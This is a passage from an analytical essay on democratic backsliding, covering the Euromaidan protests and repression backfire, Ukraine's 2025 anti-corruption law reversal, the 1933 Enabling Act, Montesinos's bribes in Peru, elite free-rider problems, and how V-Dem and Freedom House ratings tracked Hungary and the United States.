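| 1 December | 40,000 | Katchanovski: at least 100,000; OSW: 200,000–300,000; some media: over a million |
| 8 December | 100,000 | Most estimates: close to 500,000 |

The official figures are probably too low, but they still more than quadrupled in two weeks. Some of this growth might have happened without the beating. Global Voices (2013) reports that organisers called a rally for 1 December after Yanukovych failed to sign the agreement on 29 November, so people angry about the beating already had a time and place to meet. On the two weekdays after that rally, the crowd in central Kyiv was only about ten thousand.

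Democratic Initiatives Foundation's *Maidan-2013* (2013) reports a survey of 1,037 people on the Maidan on 7 and 8 December, who could name up to three reasons for coming. Almost 70% named the beating and repression, 53.5% named the unsigned agreement, and only 18.9% named the decline of democracy or the danger of dictatorship.

Many of the protesters evidently objected to the quieter steps Yanukovych had taken in 2010 and 2011, but few gave them priority. When people could support as many demands as they liked, about 38% wanted to bring back the 2004 constitutional reform, and about as many wanted Tymoshenko's release. When they had to choose the three most important demands, those figures fell to 7.4% and 8.7%, while 58.1% chose the release of arrested protesters and an end to repression. The survey took place a week after the beating and reached only people who had come, so it may exaggerate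 the role of the most recent outrage, and it doesn't show why others stayed home in 2010.

### Backfire

Visible repression *backfires* when it increases resistance instead of reducing it. Hess and Martin (2006), in *Repression, backfire, and the theory of transformative events*, argue that this happens only if an audience sees the act as unjust and news of it reaches enough receptive people that the authorities have to take their outrage into account. Their example is the Los Angeles police officers who beat Rodney King in 1991. Other officers had beaten people more severely, but a bystander filmed this beating and television stations broadcast the tape.

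They list five ways in which officials try to dampen outrage. Yanukovych's government tried most of them:

- *Covering up the act.* This was hopeless in Kyiv, because Radio Svoboda posted footage from security cameras on YouTube.
- *Discrediting the victims.* Prime Minister Mykola Azarov accused the opposition of attempting a coup.
- *Reinterpreting the act as something else.* Officials said that the police had cleared the square to put up a Christmas tree.
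- *Using official channels*, such as inquiries, to suggest that somebody is dealing with the matter. Yanukovych and Azarov both criticised the use of force and announced an investigation.
- *Intimidating or bribing* participants and witnesses. Police arrested protesters, and their release then became the most popular demand on the Maidan.

Hess and Martin developed this account from three cases: the beatings that followed Gandhi's Salt March in 1930, the Indonesian army's massacre of protesters in East Timor in 1991, and the arrest of an American doctor for giving cancer patients an unapproved drug. They present their conclusions as hypotheses and think repression usually does not backfire. They expect arrests, trials and other institutional repression to backfire only if a sizeable movement already exists or a related one is easy to mobilize. Tymoshenko's case fits this only loosely, because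 she had the support of a party but it could not gather much of a crowd.

The same act can also seem unjust to one audience and not to another. About a fifth of Ukrainians took part in the protests that followed, which lasted until Yanukovych fled in February 2014. KHPG's *One in Five Ukrainians took part in EuroMaidan* (2014) describes a survey in which 70% of people in western Ukraine saw the protests as citizens' conscious struggle to defend their rights, but only 3.2% did in the eastern Donbas region.

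### When repression raises or lowers turnout

Researchers disagree about whether repression increases or reduces mobilization overall, partly because they study different kinds of repression. In Germany in the early 1990s, police action at extreme-right protests tended to increase mobilization. Bans, trials and court rulings against activists reduced it, possibly because they seemed more legitimate, were applied more consistently, and weakened the organisations that would have arranged the next protest. The contrast is the same as in Ukraine. Few outsiders sympathised with the German movement, so sympathy for the victims cannot fully explain it.

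Even extreme violence does not always stop people from coordinating. *After the Massacre* (2006) examines 31 brutal repressions and finds that news usually spread widely enough, and enough leaders remained, for people to organise a protest in response. But overall levels of protest can hide opposite reactions among individuals. *The rebel alliance strikes back* (2017) follows individual members of the Republic of New Africa, a Black nationalist group in the United States, and finds that some became more active after repression while others dropped out.

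Researchers at the Center for Society Research in Kyiv counted 3,950 protests between 21 November 2013 and 23 February 2014, according to the International Renaissance Foundation's *Monitoring of protests, repression, and concessions during the events of Maidan*. One in three met with repression. The researchers concluded that protesters' violence was a response to the government's. That may be true of the period as a whole, but it was not true of every clash. On 1 December about a thousand people, led by militant groups, attacked a police cordon at the presidential offices, and at first the police only pushed them back.

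The ten-group example from the South Korean case helps explain why the same violence can either backfire or succeed. If a beating raises each group's chance of seeing a violation from 0.4 to 0.6, a group that sees one has a 0.73 chance of finding enough partners, up from 0.27. It then joins if it would lose 1 from a failed attempt. But the beating also shows people how much they might lose if they fail. If that loss rises to 6, a group needs a 0.75 chance of success before it will join, so it stays home even though more groups are angry than before.

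Yanukovych may have angered people without frightening them enough to deter them. On 1 December the police withdrew as the march approached the Maidan, and for the next few days they didn't disturb the people occupying it, so others could conclude that joining was fairly safe. OSW called the original decision to use force "irrational and incomprehensible", since the protests had already been weakening.

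Alexander Lukashenko of Belarus was more ruthless and more consistent. Tens of thousands of people protested against a fraudulent election in August 2020 (Hellmeier and Bernhard 2022, *Mass Mobilization and Regime Change*). His security forces suppressed the protests over the following months, and he kept power. The repression was plain to see, and presumably many more people disapproved than were willing to risk prison. Belarus is therefore a serious counterexample to the claim that visible repression generally backfires.

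### Rulers who hide their violence

Even a ruler who could win by force has reasons to avoid it. *Informational Autocrats* (Guriev and Treisman, 2019) argues that many recent dictators rule mainly by controlling information. In its account, most citizens can't directly observe whether the leader is competent, but a better-informed elite can. The leader bribes or censors that elite and uses propaganda to persuade everyone else that he governs well. Open violence would damage that image, so he avoids it or conceals his part in it.

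Guriev and Treisman collected data on leaders who came to power after 1945 and ruled a non-democracy for at least five years. They grouped the leaders by the decade in which they took office.

| Share of leaders with | Earlier group | Leaders who took office in the 2000s |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10 political killings a year | 62% (1980s) | 28% |
| More than 1,000 political prisoners in the worst year | 59% (1970s) | 16% |
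| More than 100 political prisoners in the worst year | 88% (1970s) | 44% |
| Allegations of torturing dissidents | 96% (1980s) | 74% |

Some of this decline might only reflect rulers getting better at hiding killings. Guriev and Treisman reply that human rights groups now monitor far more closely, which should push the recorded numbers up. That answer seems good for mass killings and large prison populations, which are hard to hide, but weaker for a handful of suspicious deaths. The data also don't show that fear of backfire caused the decline. Guriev and Treisman emphasise the spread of higher education, and mention the human rights movement, new technology and the declining appeal of authoritarian ideologies as other likely causes.

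One of their anecdotes shows how a ruler might reason about it. Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's long-serving leader, said that when students occupied their schools, he cordoned off the area, cut off water and electricity, and told the parents that dysentery was going to spread. The protest ended without a fight. He later contrasted this with the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989, which Chinese leaders carried out when the world's television cameras were already in Beijing.

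If many rulers think this way, those who expect violence to backfire will avoid it, and those who use it will tend to be confident, desperate or careless. Researchers who compare the cases where rulers used violence may then underestimate how often it would backfire if every ruler tried it.

### July 2025: a legal change that people noticed at once

On 22 July 2025, Ukraine's parliament passed a bill that began as a measure on missing persons. According to Euromaidan Press (2025), lawmakers added last-minute amendments that made NABU, which investigates corruption, and SAPO, which prosecutes it, dependent on the prosecutor general. The amendments let the prosecutor general take cases away from the two anti-corruption agencies, close investigations and give them binding orders. RBC-Ukraine reports that the bill received 263 votes, 37 more than it needed, after opponents had tried to block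 the podium. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy signed it the same day.

The change was as technical as many of Orbán's, and no beatings had preceded it, yet people demonstrated in Kyiv, Lviv, Odesa and Dnipro. JURIST's *Ukraine parliament restores anti-corruption agency independence following mass protests* calls these the largest protests since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. Within days Zelenskyy proposed a new bill to restore the agencies' independence. Parliament passed it on 31 July, nine days after the first law, by 331 votes with nine abstentions (Euronews, 2025), and it took effect the next day.

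Several things probably made the July law easier to understand than the 2010 court ruling. Ukrainians already knew the two agencies and what they were for. Associated Press' *Ukraine's Parliament approves law restoring independence of anti-graft* (2025) reports that Transparency International's Ukrainian branch called them one of the most significant reforms since the 2014 revolution. People could also guess who might benefit from the law, because the agencies had investigated men close to Zelenskyy, including a former deputy prime minister and a former business partner. Zelenskyy said he wanted to speed up investigations and remove Russian meddling, but he gave no details of it. Activists accused him of retaliation.

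Many people wanted Ukraine to join the EU, and protesters feared that the law would endanger its accession. EU officials also objected to the law. In effect, the EU had helped to set a standard that Ukrainians could use to judge the change without reading the bill. In 2010, by contrast, the Venice Commission's secretary had said only that it was surprising and unusual for a court to cancel a constitution after six years.

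Speed and secrecy may have made people suspicious, but they can't have been enough by themselves. In October 2010 parliament gave Yanukovych control over government budgets after about an hour of debate, and no comparable protests followed. By 2025 Ukrainians also remembered that protesters had forced him from power. A musician serving in the army told The Kyiv Independent (2025) that there were young people ready to show up again if necessary.

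The speed of the protests is better evidence that people understood the law than Zelenskyy's retreat. Michigan Public's *Ukraine approves law restoring independence of anti-graft watchdogs following backlash* (2025) attributes his retreat to both public outcry and pressure from the EU, whose support Ukraine needed in the war. Zelenskyy could also undo the law with one vote and lose little. If he had been as independent of foreign governments as Orbán was in 2011, the same crowds might have achieved much less.

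## Germany in 1933 and Peru in the 1990s: elites who handed over power

Ukraine's lawmakers backed down in July 2025 after people protested. Lawmakers, judges, party leaders and media owners can also stop a power grab before anyone has to protest, because a leader usually needs their votes, rulings or broadcasts. In Germany in 1933, most of parliament voted to let Adolf Hitler rule without it. In Peru in the late 1990s, the head of the secret police bribed the people who could have stopped the president, keeping receipts for the payments.

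### The Enabling Act

President Paul von Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933, at the head of a coalition of Nazis and conservative nationalists. On the night of 27 February, a fire broke out in the Reichstag, the parliament building. The government then suspended basic rights by decree. Police were already arresting Communists, Social Democrats and trade unionists when Germans voted on 5 March. According to the Bundestag's *National Socialism (1933 - 1945)*, the Nazis won 43.9% of the vote and their partners 8%.

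On 21 March Hitler submitted the Enabling Act, which would let his government make laws without parliament for four years, even laws that contradicted the constitution. Such a change required a two-thirds majority. The coalition was 31 votes short even after illegally excluding the Communists, according to *The Enabling Act (March 24, 1933)* and a related page from German History in Documents and Images. All 81 Communist deputies were under arrest, in hiding or in exile.

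Hitler therefore negotiated with the Centre Party, which represented many German Catholics. He promised to respect the integrity of the Catholic Church and claimed he would use the new powers only in emergencies. When the deputies met on 23 March, armed Nazi paramilitaries stood guard inside and outside the hall, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *The Enabling Act abolishes the separation of powers*. A crowd outside demanded full powers for Hitler and threatened trouble if he didn't get them.

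The act passed by 444 votes to 94, with only the Social Democrats voting against it. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *When the center no longer holds* (2025) quotes the political scientist Daniel Ziblatt, who says the Centre could have blocked the act by joining them. Based on the final count, though, the Centre's Bavarian sister party would have had to vote against it too. Opponents needed 180 of the 538 votes cast, 86 more than they had, and the Centre had just over 70 deputies.

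Eight days later the government used its new powers to abolish the autonomy of the German states. The Reichstag met only 19 more times and passed seven laws, while the government issued 986. The Centre soon dissolved under Nazi pressure, as Der Spiegel (2026) notes in a profile of Ziblatt.

Hitler won the two-thirds majority the constitution required for the Enabling Act by locking up some deputies and frightening others. *Why Democracies Survive* (Brownlee and Miao 2022) classes the act as an overt self-coup, unlike the slower takeovers of this century. That seems right about the pace, since Hitler had been chancellor for less than eight weeks. But the vote probably made it easier for officials and judges to go on obeying him, an advantage that gradual power grabs share.

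### Why the Centre Party voted yes

The Centre's deputies met twice on 23 March. In the morning Heinrich Brüning, who had been chancellor until 1932, called the bill "the most monstrous thing that has ever been requested from a parliament". The party chairman, a priest named Ludwig Kaas, said the party had to preserve its soul but would face unpleasant consequences if it rejected the bill. In the afternoon three deputies, including another former chancellor, Joseph Wirth, said they opposed it. Kaas told the meeting that nobody could take responsibility for voting alone and that the vote had to be "depersonalized". In the end no Centre deputy voted against the bill.

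The sociologist Ivan Ermakoff reconstructs these meetings in Politika's *Abdication and political collapse*. He calls what the deputies did *abdication*, meaning that a group gives up its own power, and criticizes three common explanations for it.

Coercion is the most obvious explanation for the Centre's yes vote. But the Nazis threatened the Social Democrats more than the Centre, and all 94 Social Democrats who could attend voted no. Some of them had considered abstaining to keep open the chance of an accommodation with the regime, which suggests they thought they still had something to lose. The comparison doesn't rule out fear as the Centre's motive, though, because Hitler had offered the party assurances about the Church, so its deputies could hope to protect something by voting yes.

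Other people blame miscalculation. Oskar Farny, one of the Centre's deputies, wrote after the war that nobody in 1933 could have known where Hitler was heading. That is hard to believe, because Hitler had testified in court in 1930 that his party meant to take power legally, and he was open about his plan to overthrow the republic afterwards. In February 1933 another Centre deputy, Eugen Bolz, publicly warned that the Nazis wanted a state entitled to do anything. A confidential party memo from early March contained a reminder of the fate of the Catholic party in Fascist Italy, along with rumours that the Centre would be eliminated too. Ermakoff suspects that many deputies who said they had been deceived came to believe it only after the vote, because it justified their choice.

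Friedrich Dessauer, a Centre deputy, wrote to Brüning a few days after the vote that it had been one of the hardest decisions of his life. People who welcome a change don't usually agonise over it, so his letter is some evidence against the view of some historians that the Centre voted out of ideological sympathy and was never very committed to parliamentary democracy.

Ermakoff's explanation is that most of the deputies were undecided and were watching one another. In a threatened group, a few people will resist no matter what the others do, and a few will change sides early. The rest mainly want to avoid standing alone, so the group could end up either resisting or giving in.

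He describes two ways such a group can align. In the first, a cascade, some people commit themselves publicly, the most easily persuaded follow, and their example persuades others. On the night of 4 August 1789, for example, nobles in the French National Assembly at first reacted angrily to attacks on feudal privilege. Then the duc de Châtelet renounced his own feudal rights, other nobles hurried to do the same, and by about 2:30 a.m. the assembly had abolished the legal order that set them apart. In the second process, nobody moves first. People guess what the group will do, from private conversations or from how they expect a public event to affect everyone, and act on that guess.

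This account fits the records of the Centre's meetings well, and it resembles the earlier example with ten groups, in which everyone resisting and nobody acting could both be stable. Kaas in effect gave the waverers a focal point for giving in. But the theory is hard to test, because it would have explained a unanimous refusal equally well. Parties also often vote as a bloc on ordinary bills, so the Centre's unanimity is not strong evidence by itself. Alignment is also compatible with coercion, since fear can explain why no deputy wanted to vote no alone, while alignment explains why they all ended up on the same side.

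### Politicians who expect to control an outsider

Hitler could ask for the Enabling Act only because conservatives had already let him into government. Franz von Papen, a former chancellor, encouraged Hindenburg to appoint him. According to Jones (2024), Papen thought he had "boxed" Hitler in with respectable conservatives and could use him to push through his own agenda. Only two other Nazis joined the cabinet, but Wilhelm Frick became interior minister and Hermann Göring also took charge of the police in Prussia, by far the largest state. Papen had focused on the number of Nazi ministers and overlooked their control of the police. Miscalculation therefore explains his choice in January much better than it explains the Centre's vote in March.

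This is *co-optation*, in which established politicians bring an outsider into the system because they expect to benefit from his support and control him. Juan Linz, in *The Breakdown of Democratic Regimes* (1978), used the term "semi-loyal" for politicians who don't attack democracy themselves but excuse or cooperate with those who do. Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt built on his work in *How Democracies Die* (2018). They argue that party leaders should refuse alliances with anyone who rejects democratic rules, denies that opponents are legitimate, tolerates violence or is ready to restrict civil liberties. Belgium's Catholic Party did something like this in 1937, when it joined its Liberal and Socialist rivals against the far-right leader Léon Degrelle in a Brussels by-election, which he lost badly.

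But a party that refuses the alliance may lose office, and a rival party may accept it instead. Ziblatt (2025), in *Warnungen aus Weimar*, argues that leaders like Kaas persuade themselves that surrender is a strategy. They help bring about long-term authoritarian rule to spare their party immediate punishment. The opposite danger is that party leaders call an outsider undemocratic when he mainly threatens their jobs.

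### Peru: a self-coup that most people supported

In April 1992, President Alberto Fujimori closed Peru's Congress and suspended the constitution. Although anyone could see what he had done, opinion polls soon found that most Peruvians approved.

Fujimori had taken over a country in crisis. Inflation reached 7,540% in 1990, and the war with the Shining Path, a Maoist guerrilla movement, would kill about 69,000 people. He said he needed more power to fight terrorism. The public had already approved of the self-coup by the time police captured the movement's leader that September. The novelist Mario Vargas Llosa, who had lost the 1990 election to Fujimori, later said that people saw him as "a strongman who would defend people against the terrorists".

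Visibility therefore doesn't produce resistance unless people also object to what they see. In the ten-group example's terms, *q* may have been low in Peru even though everybody knew about the act. Many Peruvians may also have recognised a violation and decided it was worth it, as Graham and Svolik's model would predict for voters who care a lot about security.

The self-coup also made quieter methods easier later. With Congress closed, Fujimori gained control over the judges. A 1995 "reform" created provisional judges whom the government could dismiss, and by 1997 they made up 73% of the judiciary.

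### What Montesinos paid

Vladimiro Montesinos ran Peru's intelligence service for Fujimori. He made people sign receipts and even contracts for their bribes, and he filmed many of the meetings so he could threaten anyone who turned against him. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) uses these records to compare the payments he made from 1998 to 2000, when his main aim was to win Fujimori a third term.

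| Whom he paid | Typical monthly payment | Estimated monthly total |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | $5,000–$10,000 in the higher courts | $250,000 |
| Politicians | $5,000–$20,000 | Less than $300,000 |
| Television channels | $500,000–$1.5 million for the largest | More than $3 million |

The total for judges is partly a guess because figures are missing for 26 of them, but the gap is far too large for the missing figures to matter. The channel with the most viewers received about five times as much as all the opposition politicians together. For $500,000 a month, another channel let Montesinos review its news programmes before they aired and agreed not to mention any candidate without his written approval.

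McMillan and Zoido conclude that television was the strongest check on the government, because Montesinos was willing to pay the most to remove it. One of the two reasons they give for the high price is that channel owners had more bargaining power than politicians. Fujimori's party won 51 of the 120 seats in Congress in 2000, so it needed ten more for a majority. Montesinos paid 12 opposition members to change parties and another five to stay in theirs and inform for him. He had 69 opposition members to choose from, so he could replace anyone who asked for too much. But he needed every widely watched channel, because any one of them could expose him, so each owner could hold out for a high price.

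The other reason is that television helps citizens solve Weingast's coordination problem. When people see a violation on television, they also know that many others have seen it.

McMillan and Zoido write the value of control to Montesinos as *V*(*M*, *J*), where *M* is 1 if he controls the media and *J* is 1 if he controls the judges. They argue that *V*(1, 1) > *V*(1, 0) > 0, but *V*(0, 1) = 0. Controlling the judges was useful to him only if he also controlled the media.

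The prices alone can't prove this. Politicians were cheap partly because Montesinos had many to choose from, so the price of one vote doesn't measure how much an independent Congress could have done to stop him. Television owners were also richer, although many were in debt, which may have made them easier to buy. And Montesinos was preparing for an election, when news coverage is especially valuable.

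His downfall is better evidence. On 14 September 2000 an opposition congressman, Fernando Olivera, played a tape at a press conference that showed Montesinos bribing a politician to change sides. Channel N, a small cable channel that Montesinos had not bribed, showed it repeatedly. It had only tens of thousands of viewers, but the bribed channels then broadcast the tape too, despite Montesinos's threats. Fujimori fled to Japan and resigned by fax. Peruvians had long suspected corruption, but now they had proof and knew that everyone else had it too. Television alone could not have done this, because somebody first had to obtain the tape and be willing to show it.

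### Why elites leave the risk to each other

Besides the coordination problem, elites often face a *free-rider problem*. Each gains if somebody restrains the leader, but would rather others bore the burden. Someone who expects many others to resist may therefore have less reason to join them.

Suppose 20 legislators can defeat a leader's bill if at least 12 vote against it. Each of the 20 gains 5 if the bill fails, but the leader will punish anyone who votes against it, which takes away 2. If 12 vote no, each of them still gains 3 overall. But a legislator who expects 12 others to vote no does better by voting yes, because she gains the 5 without being punished. If she expects only 10 others to vote no, her no vote would lose her 2 and the bill would still pass. Voting no is better for her only if exactly 11 others do so, because her vote then decides the result.

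If she is unsure what the others will do, she needs more than a 40% chance that her vote will be decisive to vote no. When the other 19 decide independently, each with the same probability of voting no, that chance is at most about 18%. So everyone votes yes, and the bill passes even though all 20 would have been better off defeating it.

The legislators can avoid this by agreeing which 12 will vote no. None of the 12 can then gain by backing out, because the bill would pass. But everyone would prefer to be one of the other eight, and the leader needs to bribe or frighten only one of the 12. A party can do better by committing all its members to vote the same way, so that nobody can leave the risk to others. The Social Democrats voted together against Hitler. Kaas also asked his party to vote together, but doing so spread the responsibility for giving in among its members.

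Montesinos bribed enough politicians to have two more votes than he needed, so that no single one was decisive. Each could tell himself that refusing would change nothing. An honest judge who exposed corrupt colleagues would likewise have struggled to get coverage in the captured media, which could also have slandered him.

Elites find it harder to act together when there are many of them and their interests conflict. *Can't coalesce, can't constrain* (Kaire 2022) argues that a dictator may therefore be safer sharing power with many groups than with a few. Kaire measures the capacity of elites to act together in 204 autocracies between 1946 and 2017 as *P* + *CP*, where *P* is how much power the ruler shares and *C* is how cohesive the elites are. If the ruler shares no power, cohesion doesn't help the elites. If *C* runs from 0 to 1, a completely divided elite has half the capacity of a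 completely united one with the same share of power. The formula assumes this relationship and so can't prove it, and elites in a democracy have courts and elections that most of the elites Kaire studied lack. As an example, Kaire cites Miguel de la Madrid, a former president of Mexico, who recalled that his power grew as the regime admitted new political forces, because the old guard realised that he could do without their support.

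Elites can also make punishing them more damaging to the state. Ertürk (2019), in *Elite collective agency and the state*, points out that a state's threats are less credible when carrying them out would hurt the state, and that elites can influence how much it would hurt. In Peru, Baruch Ivcher, the main owner of Channel 2, said he had turned down a $19 million bribe. In 1997 his channel reported on torture inside the intelligence service and on Montesinos's unexplained income. The government took away Ivcher's citizenship, which disqualified him from owning a channel, and a compliant judge gave control to minority shareholders who depended on Montesinos. People demonstrated in Lima, Peru's Catholic bishops objected, and the US House of Representatives later condemned the interference. Punishing one owner had already done the government considerable political damage. It might not have been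 able to punish every owner if they had all refused bribes, but the others accepted them.

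## Hungary and the United States in the democracy indices: how late the measures move

Peruvians got proof of Montesinos's bribery from a videotape. A gradual power grab rarely produces proof that clear, so journalists, researchers and foreign governments often turn to yearly democracy ratings to see how far a leader has gone. These ratings took most of a decade to reclassify Hungary under Viktor Orbán, but V-Dem reclassified the United States after one year of Donald Trump's second presidency.

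### How expert answers become scores and categories

V-Dem asks experts on each country to rate several hundred features of its politics, such as how hard the government tries to censor the media. Typically five or more experts rate each feature, according to the V-Dem Steering Committee's *Release statement for version 16 of the V-Dem dataset*. A statistical model combines their ratings, adjusting for differences in how strict and reliable the experts are.

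V-Dem then builds indices that run from 0 to 1. The electoral index, *E*, covers elections, the right to vote, and freedom of expression and association. The liberal component, *C*, covers civil liberties, the rule of law, and how well courts and the legislature constrain the executive. If *e* is *E* raised to the power 1.585, the Liberal Democracy Index is

*L* = 0.25*e* + 0.25*C* + 0.5*eC*

Half the weight is on the product of the two parts, so a country needs both free elections and working checks to score well. In 2025 Hungary's *E* was 0.42 and its *C* was 0.67, which gives an *L* of about 0.32.

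A separate scheme sorts countries into liberal democracies, electoral democracies, electoral autocracies and closed autocracies. To count as a democracy, a country needs an *E* above 0.5 and adequate ratings for its elections. To count as a liberal democracy, it also needs a *C* above 0.8 and high ratings on access to justice and the clarity of its laws. A country can therefore have a higher *L* than another but fall in a less democratic category. V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) lists Italy as a liberal democracy with an *L* of 0.64 and Canada as an electoral democracy with 0.74, though it marks each as possibly belonging in the other's category.

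Freedom House uses a simpler method. Its analysts and advisers score 25 questions about political rights and civil liberties from 0 to 4, and the total determines whether a country is Free, Partly Free or Not Free.

### Why Hungary's downgrades came so late

Freedom House moved Hungary from Free to Partly Free in February 2019, in its edition covering 2018. V-Dem announced in March 2020 that Hungary was no longer a democracy, and now dates the change to 2018. By then, Orbán had made his main legal changes many years earlier.

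| Change in Hungary | Year | Years until Freedom House's downgrade | Years until V-Dem's announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media laws | 2010 | 9 | 10 |
| New constitution | 2011 | 8 | 9 |
| New electoral law | 2011 | 8 | 9 |
| Capture of the Constitutional Court | 2013 | 6 | 7 |

Publication delay explains little of this gap. V-Dem's scores describe the situation on 31 December, and its report comes out the following March, so a law passed in January first shows up in a report about 14 months later. But V-Dem's annual reports only began in 2017, so nobody could look up Hungary in one during Orbán's first seven years in office.

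Most of the delay is probably due to how far a score must fall to cross the category boundary. On V-Dem's current figures, Hungary's *L* fell from about 0.77 in 2009 to 0.32 in 2025. Nearly half of that fall happened in little more than four years, by about 2014, but Hungary stayed on the democratic side of the line for several more years. A country that starts with an *E* of 0.85 and loses 0.04 a year takes nine years to fall below 0.5, even if the experts notice every step immediately. Watching the score would have given a much earlier warning than waiting for the category to change.

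The experts' own delay is harder to measure, because V-Dem recalculates its whole dataset every year with new experts and better data. Today's score for 2011 therefore partly reflects what people have learned since. But the method itself causes some delay, because experts rate the quality of elections only in years when a country holds one. Hungary's 2011 electoral law could not affect those ratings until people voted under it in April 2014. V-Dem now dates the end of Hungarian democracy to 2018, which was also an election year.

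V-Dem's list of "autocratizing" countries, meaning those becoming less democratic, has a similar delay. V-Dem lists a country only after its *E* has fallen by more than 0.01 in a year and such falls have added up to more than 0.1 within several years. It then backdates the start of the decline. A country losing 0.02 a year would take more than five years to be listed. Cambodia joined the list only in the 2026 report, which dates the start of its decline to 2015. Nord and colleagues defend the high threshold because smaller changes may be errors in the data. Anyone who sets a threshold for an AI system's influence will also have to weigh the risk of false alarms against the risk of detecting a real change late.

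In March 2026, a month before Orbán lost an election, V-Dem still classed Hungary as an electoral autocracy. His defeat doesn't prove the label wrong, because V-Dem uses it for countries whose multiparty elections are not free or fair enough, and international observers found that the 2026 campaign had not been a level playing field. But anyone who took "autocracy" to mean that voters could no longer remove Orbán was mistaken.

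### Have the experts become too pessimistic?

Ratings that depend on expert judgement could also fall because the experts' standards have changed. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng looked at more objective indicators, such as how often governing parties lose elections, and found little evidence of a global decline in democracy over the previous decade. They suggest that experts may have grown more pessimistic, perhaps from reading so much about democratic decline, and rated the same conduct more harshly. They also allow that leaders may now undermine democracy in ways only an expert would notice.

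Carl Henrik Knutsen and colleagues, several of them from V-Dem, replied that indicators like election defeats cover only part of democracy and that collecting them takes judgement too. They also found little sign of the suspected bias in V-Dem's data.

Such objective indicators can miss facts like who controlled Hungary's broadcasters. By these measures, Orbán's victories in 2014, 2018 and 2022 would look much like those of any popular prime minister, and his defeat in 2026 would count as a sign of healthy competition. But a critic can fairly answer that an index based on opinion is not evidence of its own accuracy, and that experts who read the same newspapers may all make the same mistake.

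The two sides may disagree less than it seems about elections, the subject that Little and Meng's indicators cover best. In a commentary in Nord and colleagues' report, Knutsen and three other principal investigators of V-Dem find that in countries that still hold elections, V-Dem's average rating of how free and fair those elections are has hardly changed over the past decade. So the experts, like Little and Meng, do not report a collapse in this area. Freedom of expression and of organisation have declined, however, and recent coups have replaced elected officials in several countries.

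This pattern is also some evidence against general pessimism, which would probably have lowered the ratings of elections too. Between 2024 and 2025, 175 of 179 countries had no statistically significant change in their *L*. Pessimism could still have mainly affected the ratings of freedoms that are hard to observe, or of countries that are constantly in the news.

### The United States in 2025

The United States was one of the few countries that changed significantly. Its *L* fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025, a drop of 24%, and its rank fell from 20th to 51st. For the first time in over 50 years, V-Dem did not classify it as a liberal democracy.

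| | Hungary | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Last year before the decline | 2009 | 2023 |
| *L* in that year | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| *L* in 2025 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| Average fall per year | 0.03 | 0.11 |

Nord and colleagues compare the speed of the American decline to that of some coups. Since 2000 only six countries have had a larger fall in one year, five of them after military coups and the sixth, Tunisia, after a self-coup. The V-Dem Institute went further and said that American democracy was deteriorating much faster than any other democracy in modern times, but this seems to leave out democracies that coups ended overnight. A safer claim is that no prominent elected leader who took power in steps has lowered the index so fast.

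The rating for how well Congress constrains the president fell the most, from 0.86 to 0.61. On a scale from 0 to 4, the experts' rating of whether Congress investigates the executive in practice fell from 3.7 in 2023 to 2.3 in 2025. Freedom of expression fell from 0.94 to 0.73 over the same two years. The rating for the courts fell much less, from 0.90 to 0.84 in 2025.

Nord and colleagues write that Congress, which Trump's party controlled, "seems to have abdicated its constitutional role". The administration cancelled or redirected money that Congress had already assigned, and the Senate often failed to check Trump's nominees. In 2025 Trump signed 225 executive orders, while Congress passed 49 laws, most of them minor. The count of laws is weak evidence, since one of the 49 was an enormous tax and spending law. The lack of resistance over spending is stronger evidence, because control of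 public money is Congress's main power over a president. Members of Congress could let its powers lapse by doing nothing, whereas the Reichstag in 1933 voted to hand its powers over. Without such a vote, opponents had no obvious date on which to object.

Ratings of the elections didn't change, because they still reflect the 2024 vote. *E* nevertheless fell from 0.84 to 0.74, because it also includes freedom of expression. *C* and *E* contributed about equally to the drop in the American score. Under the formula, the score would have dropped to about 0.66 if only *C* had fallen, and to about 0.65 if only *E* had.

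### Doubts about the American rating

Figures compiled by the Pew Research Center show a much smaller decline in other indices. The EIU is the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company.

| Year | V-Dem (0–1) | Freedom House (0–100) | EIU (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 0.83 | 89 | 7.98 |
| 2017 | 0.75 | 86 | 7.98 |
| 2020 | 0.73 | 83 | 7.92 |
| 2023 | 0.79 | 83 | 7.85 |
| 2024 | 0.75 | 84 | 7.85 |
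| 2025 | 0.57 | 81 | 7.65 |

In 2025 the United States' score fell by 18% of the full scale in V-Dem's index, 3% in Freedom House's and 2% in the EIU's. V-Dem's score also fell the most of the three in 2017, the first year of Trump's first term, and then partly recovered, while Freedom House's did not. V-Dem's index might register changes sooner, or its experts might react more strongly to whoever is president. The indices also measure different things, and V-Dem's gives a lot of weight to checks on the executive, where its experts saw most of the damage.

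The experts' own position may affect their ratings too. Most of V-Dem's experts worldwide have doctorates, and many are academics. In 2025 the Trump administration used federal funding to pressure American universities, so experts who worked there were rating a government that had threatened their employers. That may have led them to judge it more harshly, but they also had direct knowledge of what it was doing.

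V-Dem's principal investigators disagree about how to present the results. In the commentary, four of them object to "inflated language", arbitrary category boundaries and a lack of attention to uncertainty, but they stand by the data and call the American decline "the big story" of the year. The V-Dem Steering Committee gives a range of 0.51 to 0.62 for the American score, and even the top of that range is far below the 2024 estimate of 0.75. The loss of liberal democracy status is less certain, and V-Dem marks the United States, like Canada, as a country that might still belong in the higher category.

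The comparison with Hungary has another weakness, which V-Dem's critics could make more of. Experts rated the United States in 2025 as events unfolded, but Hungary's scores for its first years under Orbán include later judgements. The experts rating the United States also knew from Hungary how an attack on courts and broadcasters could end, so they may have recognised in months what observers of Hungary took years to see.

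Many Americans objected quickly too. Nord and colleagues report that 7 million people joined about 2,700 rallies against Trump on 18 October 2025, nine months into his term, and that opponents had filed more than 600 lawsuits. The rallies drew about 2% of the US population, while the tens of thousands who marched in Budapest in January 2012 were a smaller share of Hungary's. This fits the idea that faster change provokes earlier resistance, but American opponents also had advantages that Hungarians lacked, including control of many state governments. Republicans rated American democracy more highly than Democrats did, and a low score from academics was unlikely to persuade people who already distrusted academics.

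### What the 2026 elections can change

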